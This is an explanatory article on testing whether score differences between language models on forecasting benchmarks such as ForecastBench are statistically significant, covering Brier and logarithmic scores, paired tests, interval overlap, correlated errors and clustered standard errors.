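# Statistical significance when comparing language models on a forecasting benchmark

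## What a forecasting benchmark scores, and what a significance test asks

A forecasting benchmark is a test in which AI models state probabilities for events that have not happened yet. Once the outcomes are known, the organisers score each model by how close its probabilities came to them. The answers cannot leak into a model's training data, because they do not exist when the model makes its forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes this as the ideal way to evaluate a forecaster, though the wait can last months or longer.

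The scores also depend on luck, because a model can give a well-founded 70% probability to an event that then does not happen. Neighbouring models on a leaderboard often differ by only a few thousandths of a point, and a significance test is the usual way to judge whether luck alone could easily have produced such a gap.

### From question to leaderboard

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the benchmark ForecastBench. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe its design in detail in *ForecastBench*. Its questions all have yes/no answers and come from nine sources. Four are forecasting platforms: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. These supply the market questions, many of them about one-off events, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other five are datasets: ACLED (political violence and protest), DBnomics and FRED (economic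 series), Wikipedia and Yahoo! Finance. Software generates the dataset questions by filling in templates with this data. One question from September 2025 was whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than its 30-day average over roughly the past year.

A market question takes one forecast, while a dataset question takes up to eight, one for each resolution date: 7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead, and one, three, five and ten years ahead. There can be far more scored forecasts than questions. The first published results covered 6,389 scored forecasts on 1,000 questions, half of which were pairs of simpler questions. For market questions that were still open, Karger and colleagues scored forecasts against the platform's latest crowd forecast, so those scores did not yet measure accuracy in the strict sense.

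The format has since become simpler. Each fortnightly round now has 500 questions, 250 of each type, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger). *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) explains that the software samples the questions ten days before the deadline and that teams have 24 hours to answer. The first forecasts resolve after about 14 days, and a model joins the main leaderboard after 50 days. By 11 August 2026 the benchmark had run 33 rounds, and the busiest AI entries had answered up to 3,076 resolved market questions, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the public data.

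The main leaderboard, the Tournament board, is open to any system with any tools. A Baseline board tracks models without tools, and a preliminary board ranks new entrants on dataset questions alone. A model's overall score is the unweighted average of its market score and its dataset score, after a correction for how hard its questions were.

In the market half, tournament entrants see the platform's own ten-day-old price, and some models do little more than repeat it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. A good market score can thus reflect an accurate price, and a significant difference between two such scores may have little to do with either model's own judgement.

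### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A model's overall Brier score is the average over its questions, and lower is better. Certainty in the correct outcome scores 0, certainty in the wrong one scores 1, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens.

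The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. With this sign, lower is again better. (Some writers reverse the sign of both scores, among them MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, an introduction to luck and skill in prediction tournaments.)

Take the question about riots in the Philippines, and two invented models. Model A forecasts 70% and model B 60%.

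| | Forecast | Brier, if yes | Brier, if no | Logarithmic, if yes | Logarithmic, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

Both scores are strictly proper, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes. They differ mostly at the extremes. If two models give 1% and 0.1% to an event that then happens, their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, while their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A single forecast of exactly zero for an event that happens makes a model's average logarithmic score infinite. The Brier score on any one question is at most 1, which makes averages more stable and tests on them easier to trust. But it hardly distinguishes a 1% forecast from a 0.1% forecast, a difference that matters a great deal for rare disasters.

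ForecastBench now displays its results as a Brier Index. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines the index as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, so perfect forecasts score 100% and constant forecasts of 50% score 50%. The post first described the index as strictly proper, but the Forecasting Research Institute withdrew that claim in March 2026. The conversion does not change the rankings, because it is applied after the Brier scores are averaged. The underlying Brier scores are more convenient for statistical work because they are simple averages over questions.

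### Luck in a perfect forecaster's score

Suppose an event has a true probability q and a model forecasts f. With probability q the event happens and the model scores (1 − f)². Otherwise it scores f². The expected score is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q(1 − q) + (f − q)².

The second term is the penalty for getting the probability wrong, and it is zero when f equals q. The first term remains, so even a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event expects to score q(1 − q) on each, which is 0.25 for a coin toss, 0.21 at 70%, 0.09 at 90% and just under 0.03 at 97%.

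If the true probability of a yes on the riot question is 70%, model A's forecast is perfect and its expected score is 0.21, compared with 0.22 for model B. B still gets the better score 30% of the time, when the answer is no. The difference in skill changes the expected score on this question by 0.01, while A's own score is either 0.09 or 0.49, depending on the answer.

An average Brier score therefore depends heavily on the questions. Dominus found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. On resolved market questions, the price on the forecast deadline had a Brier score of 0.077. A model that scored 0.10 on those questions would do much better than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25, but worse than the market price.

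MacKay calculates how often a worse forecaster beats a better one by luck. If every event is a fair coin toss, a forecaster who is always ten percentage points off still outscores someone who knows the true probabilities about 16% of the time over 100 questions, and about 2% of the time over 400. MacKay won a 2010 World Cup prediction tournament at the University of York by 0.002 over 64 matches, and concludes that the win was probably luck.

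We can't subtract q(1 − q) from a real score because we don't know q. But q is the same for two models that answer the same question, and much of the luck cancels in the difference between their scores.

### Standard errors, intervals and p-values

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an average. For n independent questions, it equals the standard deviation of the per-question scores divided by the square root of n. If those scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error is 0.01 with 400 questions and 0.005 with 1,600.

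A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the average to 1.96 above it. In the first ForecastBench results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an overall Brier score of 0.123 with an interval from 0.117 to 0.129, based on 6,389 forecasts. On the smaller set of questions that human forecasters had also answered, its score was almost identical at 0.122, but the interval ran from 0.099 to 0.146 because there were only 498 forecasts. The larger set had about thirteen times as many forecasts and an interval about four times narrower, which is roughly what one would expect, since the width shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts. The 95% means that if one repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, not that this particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it.

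A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the two models have the same expected score. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions were true. A two-sided p-value counts gaps in either direction, while a one-sided p-value counts gaps in only one. By convention, many researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. In the same early results, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.126 against Claude's 0.123, with a p-value of 0.096, and GPT-4o scored 0.128, with a p-value below 0.01. Only GPT-4o's gap from Claude is significant by that convention, although it is just 0.002 larger than GPT-4 Turbo's.

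In 2016 the American Statistical Association issued six principles on p-values, which are listed in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016). One is that a p-value does not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true, or the probability that chance alone produced the data. For example, suppose a developer tries 100 small changes to a prompt, and 10 of them really improve the forecasts. A test that catches eight of those 10 will also pass four or five of the 90 useless changes at the 5% threshold. More than a third of the "significant" improvements are then false, although each has a p-value below 0.05. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found that misreading p-values in this way is common even among people with advanced statistical training. It also found that people often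 believe a significant effect must be a large one.

The opposite mistake, reading a large p-value as proof of equality, matters more for current leaderboards. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The one-sided p-values ranged from 0.14 to 0.41. Such values are compatible with equal accuracy but also with a moderate gap, particularly since the superforecasters' market score rested on just 57 resolved questions, by Dominus's count in August. The case for parity has to rest on how close the scores are and how narrow the interval around the gap is. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, words a similar finding more cautiously. Ten professional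 forecasters led a team of ten bots by 0.26 points per question on that contest's scale, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935, and Wilson writes that the sample gives too little evidence to confirm that the professionals were ahead.

### Which questions the result is about

A standard error only makes sense once one has decided what would vary if someone ran the comparison again. Nothing would vary under the narrowest claim, which covers only these questions and their actual outcomes. In that case, the model with the lower average score was more accurate, and no significance test is needed.

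A slightly wider claim covers the same questions but allows that events could have gone the other way. MacKay's calculations address this kind of claim by keeping the forecasts fixed and varying only the outcomes. A model may also give a different probability when asked the same question again, which adds some noise.

Most analysts want their conclusions to extend to similar questions that the benchmark could have included but did not. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. The choice of questions then adds noise too. Model A may be better on elections and model B on share prices, and another draw could contain different proportions of each. The usual formula accounts for this because the spread of scores across the sampled questions reflects both the luck of the outcomes and the variety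 of the questions.

The significance test covers only the mixture of questions that the benchmark samples, and the ranking of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o depends on that mixture. Claude was ahead on dataset questions, 0.169 against 0.186, and GPT-4o was ahead on market questions, 0.069 against 0.078. ForecastBench gives the two types equal weight, which puts Claude in front. If market questions carried more than about two thirds of the weight, the order would reverse. The small p-value applies only to the equal-weight mixture, so it is not a reliable guide for someone who cares mainly about one-off political events.

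The widest claim, and usually the one people have in mind, is that the better model will also be better on future questions. The formula doesn't fully support this claim, because all the questions from one spring share that spring's wars, elections and markets. A model that leans towards "no change" will do well in a calm season and badly in a turbulent one, and only questions from more seasons can reveal this, however many are added from the calm one. Time horizons raise the same problem. ForecastBench's first round dates from July 2024, so none of its three-, five- or ten-year forecasts has come due, and a significant lead today is a lead on short-range questions.

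Some evidence suggests that leads shift. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board in March 2026, but only one did by mid-April, after more questions had resolved. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, attributes this drop to noise in a small sample. A change in the kind of questions resolving could have had the same effect. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on that board, so the April reversal was also a poor guide to the following months.

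### Two models and 3,000 questions

Suppose models A and B answer the same 3,000 yes/no questions, about the number of resolved market questions on ForecastBench in August 2026. The results are as follows.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Questions answered by both models | 3,000 |
| Mean Brier score, model A | 0.150 |
| Mean Brier score, model B | 0.155 |
| Mean score difference (A minus B) | −0.005 |
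| Standard deviation of one model's per-question scores | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation of the score difference | 0.09 |

The last figure is less than half the one above it because an unexpected outcome tends to worsen both models' scores. On the Brier Index, A would score 61.3% and B 60.6%. The gap of 0.005 Brier points is small but not trivial. Bastani and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the best language models were improving by about 0.016 Brier points a year, and at that rate the gap equals nearly four months of progress.

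## Comparing two models question by question

An analyst can test the 0.005 gap between models A and B in two ways. An unpaired test uses only the two averages and their standard errors, as if each model had answered its own random set of questions. A paired test uses model A's score minus model B's on each question. On the example's 3,000 questions, the gap is not significant in the unpaired test but is clearly significant in the paired test.

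### The paired test step by step

1. Subtract model B's Brier score from model A's on every question. A negative difference means that A was closer.
2. Average the 3,000 differences. The result is −0.005.
3. Divide the standard deviation of the differences, 0.09, by the square root of 3,000, which is about 54.8. The standard error is 0.0016.
4. Divide the average by its standard error. The result, z, is −3.0, and the two-sided p-value is 0.002.

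The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.0082 to −0.0018. Textbooks call this method the paired t-test. With thousands of questions, the t distribution and the normal distribution give the same interval. The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but real forecasting questions often are not.

In the unpaired test, each model's average has a standard error of 0.20/√3,000, or 0.0037. The standard error of the gap is √(0.0037² + 0.0037²), or about 0.0052, so the gap is about 1.0 standard error and the p-value is 0.33. The unpaired test would need nearly 30,000 questions per model to match the precision of the paired test.

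The two standard errors differ because of the last term in this formula:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the two models tend to score badly on the same questions. The unpaired test leaves out the covariance. If both models' scores have the same variance, the formula simplifies to 2Var(A)(1 − r), where r is the correlation between their scores. The table shows how the example would change with r.

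| Correlation between the models' scores | Standard error of the difference | Size of z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as unpaired) | 0.0052 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.0037 | 1.4 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | 0.0028 | 1.8 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.0023 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 (the example) | 0.0016 | 3.0 | 0.002 |

If two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the estimated difference. Miller gives a worked example with a reduction of only a third, because of an arithmetic error. If the scores were negatively correlated, the paired standard error would be larger than the unpaired one, but it would still be the right one to use.

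*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses two exams to explain why it helps to compare models on the same questions. If B scores 60% on last year's exam and A scores 50% on this year's, last year's questions may simply have been easier. If both take the same exam, the difference can't be due to easier questions, so the ten-point gap is stronger evidence that B is better. Two forecasters answering the same questions also share the luck in how events turn out, and most of it cancels when one's score is subtracted from the other's.

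### What a score difference is made of

Let a and b be the two models' forecasts and y the outcome, 1 or 0. Then

(a − y)² − (b − y)² = a² − b² − 2(a − b)y

because the y² terms cancel. On the riot question from earlier, with A at 70% and B at 60%, the difference is −0.07 if the answer is yes and +0.13 if it is no. The disagreement works like a bet in which A wins 0.07 or loses 0.13. The bet is fair when the true probability is 65%, halfway between the forecasts. Above that, A has the better expected score, and below it B does.

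In this formula only y is random. A yes/no outcome with probability q has variance q(1 − q), so the variance of the score difference on a fixed question is

4q(1 − q)(a − b)².

In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) derive the same expression for a benchmark that scores AI agents against Polymarket prices. With q at 70%, the difference on the riot question has a standard deviation of 0.092, half the 0.183 for A's own score. If q(1 − q) averages about 0.14, two models whose forecasts typically differ by 12 percentage points would produce the figure of 0.09 in the running example.

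Where a equals b, the difference is zero whatever happens, so only questions on which the models disagree help show which is better. Suppose A and B answered another 3,000 questions and gave identical forecasts on all of them. The mean difference and its standard error would both halve, the former to 0.0025, and z would stay at 3.0. Adding questions that leave no room for disagreement therefore shrinks the leaderboard gap without weakening the evidence for a difference. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that an agent that copies the market price always has zero difference from it, so no number of questions will reveal any skill. On market questions, much the same is true of two ForecastBench entrants that both repeat the price they see.

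Large disagreements add far more to the variance than small ones, because the variance grows with the square of the gap. Suppose two models are 5 points apart on 95% of the questions and 40 points apart on the rest, and outcomes are equally uncertain on all of them. The 150 questions with large gaps would account for more than three quarters of the variance. A few wrongly resolved questions among those 150 could decide the comparison, so all of them are worth reading before trusting the p-value.

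### Why overlapping intervals do not show a tie

The p-values quoted earlier for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o come from a 2024 ForecastBench table in which Karger and colleagues compared each model with the leader on the same questions. They calculated the p-values by resampling the score differences. The models are long out of date, but the table is still a good illustration. Here are five of its rows.

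| Model | Brier score | 95% interval | p-value against Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Share of questions on which it beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.123 | 0.117 to 0.129 | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.126 | 0.120 to 0.132 | 0.096 | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 0.128 | 0.122 to 0.133 | below 0.01 | 43% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.134 | 0.128 to 0.139 | below 0.001 | 35% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.139 | 0.133 to 0.146 | below 0.001 | 41% |

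The confidence intervals of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o overlap over most of their length, yet the p-value for the difference between the two models is below 0.01. Only GPT-4o differs significantly from the leader, and GPT-4 Turbo does not, but the table doesn't show that GPT-4 Turbo was better than GPT-4o, which would require testing those two against each other.

Part of the explanation is geometric and applies even to separate samples. Two intervals stop overlapping when the gap between the estimates exceeds the sum of the intervals' half-widths, but the standard error of that gap is smaller than the sum of the two standard errors because independent chance errors partly cancel. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, notes that two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006. In simulations, *Contrasting Diversity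 Values* found that checking whether 84% intervals overlap comes closest to reproducing a test at the 5% level. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a guide to health survey data, explains that p is below 0.05 if two 95% intervals do not overlap, but may be above or below 0.05 if they do.

Arawjo also found that AI companies often draw error bars of one standard error instead of 95% intervals, which can lead readers to make the opposite mistake. When two such bars just touch, the p-value for independent samples is about 0.16, so the difference may not be statistically significant even when there is a visible gap between the bars.

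When two models answered the same questions, a paired comparison is a better guide to whether they differ than whether their intervals overlap. Each model's interval includes luck that both models shared, which cancels out when their scores are compared question by question. In the running example, A's interval runs from 0.143 to 0.157 and B's from 0.148 to 0.162. The paired p-value is 0.002, even though each model's average lies inside the other's interval.

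Karger and colleagues illustrate the effect with an imaginary model that beats another by the same tiny amount on every question. A paired test would detect the difference however small it was and however wide the two models' separate intervals were. Real yes/no forecasts can't guarantee such an edge, because the forecast that scores better if the answer is yes scores worse if it is no. Some noise always remains in the difference between two models' scores, and readers need an interval for that difference to know how much. Miller recommends publishing one for each pair of models that matters, along with the correlation between their scores.

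### How closely models' errors move together

The running example assumes a correlation of 0.9, which is high. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports that the question scores of leading models on popular benchmarks correlate at between 0.3 and 0.7. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers, and found that the variance of the difference is usually close to the variance of one model's score, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing reduces the gap that two middling models need for significance from 11 percentage points to 8. With a correlation between 0.3 and 0.7, the gap between A and B would not be significant.

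Forecasting scores probably correlate more strongly. Judging by their intervals in the 2024 table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each had a standard error of about 0.003, so an unpaired test of their gap would have given a p-value of about 0.2. The paired test gave a p-value below 0.01, which requires a correlation of around 0.8 or higher between their scores. The p-value of 0.096 for GPT-4 Turbo also suggests a correlation of about 0.8. Both estimates are rough because the published scores have only three decimals.

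Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, correlated the signed errors (forecast minus outcome) of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The three pairs of models had correlations of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74. Some questions were old enough that their answers may have been in the training data, but removing the 154 most suspect ones only changed the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78.

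Spiro concludes that the three models are "a single oracle with noise". The correlations do not quite establish this, because every model's error includes the same outcome. Two perfect forecasters would have identical errors without sharing any bias. The distinction doesn't matter for a paired test, since shared luck and shared mistakes both cancel. It would matter to someone hoping to improve accuracy by averaging the three models, because averaging removes neither the shared luck nor the shared mistakes.

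Shared mistakes are easier to measure on tests with fixed answers, because the results don't depend on how uncertain events turn out. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. If forecasting models follow the same pattern, paired tests should help most at the top of a leaderboard, where the gaps between models are also smallest.

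A few extreme items can inflate such correlations. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports on 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates. Their average errors correlated at 0.83, but the correlation was only 0.64 to 0.67 when calculated with methods that limit the influence of items with huge magnitudes. An analyst who has the per-question scores doesn't need a correlation from another study, because the standard deviation of the score differences already reflects the correlation between the two models being compared.

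### Sign, rank, permutation and McNemar tests

The paired t-test asks whether the mean score difference is zero. Other common tests start from the same data but have different null hypotheses.

| Test | What it uses | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | The mean difference and its standard error | The mean difference is zero |
| Sign test | How many questions each model wins | Where the scores differ, each model is equally likely to win |
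| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | The ranks of the differences by size, with their signs | The differences are symmetric around zero |
| Sign-flip permutation test | The mean difference, compared with its value after random sign changes | The two models' scores on each question are interchangeable |
| McNemar's test | Questions that only one model answered correctly | Each model is equally likely to be the one that was correct |

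In a sign-flip test, the analyst tosses a coin for every question, reverses the sign of that question's difference on heads, and recomputes the mean. After perhaps 10,000 rounds, the p-value is the share of rounds with a mean at least as far from zero as the observed mean. With thousands of questions, the result nearly always matches the t-test because both depend on the mean. In the running example, both give a p-value of about 0.002.

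The sign test and the Wilcoxon test can disagree with the t-test, and with each other, however many questions there are. Suppose all 3,000 questions resemble the riot question, with A at 70% and B at 60%, and the events happen 65% of the time. A wins 1,950 questions by 0.07 and loses 1,050 by 0.13. The mean difference is zero, so the t-test and the sign-flip test show no significant difference. The sign test favors A, with a z of 16. The Wilcoxon test favors B, with a z of nearly 8, because B's wins are all larger than A's and take the highest ranks.

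Neither result is an error, because both null hypotheses are false here. The more extreme forecast tends to score slightly better on many questions and much worse on a few, so the score differences are skewed even when the models are equally accurate. Across a real benchmark, this effect cancels if each model gives the more extreme forecast about equally often, but remains if one model usually does.

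A model can even win most questions and still have a much worse mean score. If one model forecasts 99% and another forecasts 70% for events with a true probability of 70%, the first wins 70% of the questions. Its expected Brier score is 0.294, against 0.210 for the second. A leaderboard based on wins would reward this exaggeration, which a proper score is meant to prevent.

In a milder case from the 2024 table, Gemini 1.5 Pro had a better average than Claude 3 Opus, 0.134 against 0.139, but beat the leader on only 35% of questions, compared with 41% for Opus. On the smaller set that humans also answered, the general public's median forecast scored slightly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.121 against 0.122, but beat the superforecasters on only 22% of questions, compared with 31% for Claude. The table counts only the questions on which a model was strictly better, so GPT-4o's 43% does not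 mean that Claude 3.5 Sonnet won the other 57%, which may include ties.

McNemar's test is the sign test applied to right and wrong answers. It uses only the questions that exactly one of the two models got right. Suppose the first model alone is correct on 60 questions and the second alone on 40. In the exact version, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare two models on Yiddish, the p-value is the probability that 100 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 40, which is 0.057. A common approximation, set out in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), compares (|60 − 40| − 1)²/(60 + 40) = 3.61 with the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and gives the same p-value. Without the −1, a correction for small counts, the p-value would be 0.046 and the difference would be significant at the 5% level.

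In *DRBENCHER* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 20.1% of 268 questions that require looking up facts and calculating, and Gemini Flash answered 18.4%. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.243, while an unpaired test would have given roughly 0.6. Wang shows that the choice of paired method hardly matters for right/wrong answers, because when the gap is small, the t-test, the sign test and the bootstrap all reduce to the difference between the two models' win counts divided by the square root of their sum.

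That agreement does not extend to probabilities. Applying McNemar's test to forecasts would require counting anything above 50% as a yes. Forecasts of 60% and 70% would then count as the same answer, which would discard most of the evidence. For a benchmark that ranks models by mean Brier score, the t-test or the sign-flip test addresses the right hypothesis. A contrary result from the sign test is still useful because it may indicate that one model's forecasts are more extreme than the other's or that a few large misses dominate the mean.

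### One confident miss under the logarithmic score

On the Brier score, no single question can move the mean difference over 3,000 questions by more than 1/3,000. The logarithmic score has no such limit. Suppose model A leads by 0.010 per question on the logarithmic score, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.25. The lead is then 2.2 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.03. If A also gives 0.01% to an event that happens, and B gives it 10%, A scores 9.2 on that question and B scores 2.3. This one miss cuts A's average lead to 0.0077 and widens the spread of the differences, so the lead falls to 1.5 standard errors and the p-value rises to 0.13. On the Brier score, the same miss would change the mean difference by only 0.00006.

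Under a logarithmic score, a forecast of zero for an event that happens gets an infinite score, which makes comparison impossible. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), a study of human forecasters, reports that forecasts of exactly 0 and 1 were not uncommon in its data and would need adjusting under this score. The usual adjustment is to set a floor, such as treating every forecast below 1% as 1%. The choice of floor can determine whether the difference between two models is statistically significant. In the example above, a 1% floor would bring the p-value back to about 0.046, if it left A's other scores unchanged, while a 0.01% floor would leave it at 0.13. An analyst should therefore choose the floor before seeing the outcomes.

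Repeating the test without the worst question shows how much that question affects the result. But the logarithmic score is designed to penalize confident misses, so the result without that question can't simply replace the full result. If one badly forecast rare event erases A's lead, the data contain too few such events to show which model forecasts them better.

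## Correlated questions and the effective number of observations

The paired test on models A and B gave a z of −3.0 by treating the 3,000 questions as independent, but forecasting questions are often correlated. If 40 of them concern one war, a single ceasefire can settle most of them. The average score difference is still a fair estimate, but its usual standard error is too small, and so is the p-value.

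### How 1,000 questions became 6,389 forecasts

ForecastBench's first round contained most kinds of overlap. Karger and colleagues drew 500 ordinary questions and paired them to make 500 combination questions. For each pair, a model gave four probabilities: that both events would happen, only the first, only the second, or neither. The published results covered horizons of 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, so an ordinary dataset question could produce four scored forecasts, and a dataset combination question could produce 16. An ordinary market question produced one forecast, and a market combination question produced four. Of the 6,389 scored forecasts, 5,492 came from dataset questions.

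Many of these forecasts depend on each other by construction. Exactly one of the four combinations comes true, and each combination reuses the outcomes of two ordinary questions in the same set. A dataset question often has the same starting value at every horizon. The DBnomics questions, for example, ask whether a French weather station will record a higher average temperature on the resolution date than on the day the forecasts are due. If the due date is unusually cold, the answer tends to be yes at every horizon.

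Questions that share a template are also correlated across data series. The question bank covered 52 of these weather stations, and a warm spell usually covers much of France. The bank also held 509 questions from Yahoo! Finance. According to the list of templates in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, these all ask whether a closing price will be higher on the resolution date than on the due date, so one stock market crash would make most of the answers no.

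Market questions overlap when they concern the same event, such as questions about who will win an election, by what margin, and which party will control the legislature. Some test sets also repeat questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a set of 1,610 questions made by asking each of 322 market questions on five different dates.

Finally, one shock can affect every question that resolves in the same few weeks. *Pitfalls* cites the COVID-19 pandemic as an event likely to affect virtually every question about the real world. This risk is greatest when all forecasts share a date. For example, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, pose all 287 questions of their benchmark, FABench, as of 1 July 2026.

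### When correlated outcomes matter

With the forecasts a and b fixed, only the outcome y is random in the earlier formula for the score difference, D = a² − b² − 2(a − b)y. For two questions, therefore,

Cov(D₁, D₂) = 4(a₁ − b₁)(a₂ − b₂)Cov(y₁, y₂).

Correlated outcomes add no covariance if the models give the same forecast on either question, because one of the brackets is then zero. When two events tend to happen together, the covariance is positive if A's forecasts are higher than B's on both questions, since the same luck helps or hurts A twice. It is negative if A is higher on one question and lower on the other, and the luck then partly cancels. The signs reverse for events that exclude each other, so the covariance is positive when A is higher than B on one candidate and lower on that candidate's rival.

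Suppose ten questions depend on one ceasefire, such as whether a border crossing will reopen or whether the two sides will exchange prisoners. The ceasefire has a 50% chance of holding. Each answer has an 80% chance of being yes if it holds and a 30% chance if it fails, so the overall chance is 55%. The covariance between any two outcomes is 0.25², or 0.0625, because the ceasefire moves both probabilities up or down together by 25 percentage points.

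| Forecasts on the ten questions | Expected total difference (A minus B) if the ceasefire holds | If it fails | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 60% and B at 50% on all ten | −0.50 | +0.50 | 0.57 |
| A at 60% and B at 50% on five, the reverse on the other five | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Same forecasts, but ten unrelated events | – | – | 0.31 |

The models are equally accurate in every row, since 55% is halfway between their forecasts. The correlation more than triples the variance of the total when A is always the more optimistic model, but reduces it by about a quarter when the disagreements go in both directions. The main danger is therefore a consistent difference in one direction, such as one model always giving peace deals a higher probability than the other does.

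Score differences within a cluster can also be similar because one model is better at forecasting the cluster's topic. The formula leaves this out because it holds the forecasts fixed. If A has found better sources on a particular war, it will tend to beat B on questions about that war even if the outcomes are unrelated. A different sample of questions might include none about that war, so this similarity also adds to the uncertainty about which model is better in general.

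### The design effect

The statistician Leslie Kish developed the usual measure of this problem for surveys that interview several people in each neighbourhood. As *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the design effect is the actual variance of an average divided by the variance that the same number of independently drawn observations would give. For clusters of equal size m,

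design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Standard errors grow with the square root, so a design effect of 1.5 makes a confidence interval about 22% wider.

The relevant ρ for comparing two models is that of their score differences, which can be very different from the ρ of either model's own scores. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of software editing with repeated trials of each task, applies the formula to its paired differences to get an effective number of pairs.

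Suppose the 3,000 questions in the running example form 300 clusters of ten, with a ρ of one third. The design effect is 1 + 9/3 = 4, and the effective sample size is 750. The standard error doubles from 0.0016 to 0.0033, and the absolute value of z falls from about 3.0 to 1.5. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.011 to +0.001, which includes zero. The table shows the results for other values of ρ.

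| ρ within clusters of ten | Design effect | Effective sample size | Size of z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 3.0 | 0.002 |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 2,069 | 2.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1,579 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 1,071 | 1.8 | 0.07 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 750 | 1.5 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 10 | 300 | 1.0 | 0.34 |

When clusters are large, even a weak correlation can greatly reduce the effective number of observations. If the same questions came from 30 forecasting rounds of 100 questions each, a ρ of 0.03 within rounds would also give a design effect of about 4.

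Real clusters vary in size, which makes the simple average size misleading. Suppose 1,500 of the questions stand alone and the other 1,500 fall into 15 clusters of 100. The average size is about two if each cluster counts once, but about 50 if each question counts once, and the latter is approximately the right value for m.

### Clustered standard errors

An analyst with the question-level data does not need to estimate ρ or assume equal clusters. Miller gives a formula for the standard error of a paired difference that allows for clusters directly. In words:

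1. Subtract the overall mean difference from each question's score difference.
2. Add up the results within each cluster.
3. Square each cluster's total, and add the squares.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of questions.

Within a cluster, deviations in the same direction add up before the total is squared, and deviations in opposite directions cancel. If every question is its own cluster, this gives the ordinary standard error. In the running example, the 300 cluster totals have a typical size of 0.57, about the same as in the first row of the ceasefire table. The standard error is √300 × 0.57/3,000, which is 0.0033 again.

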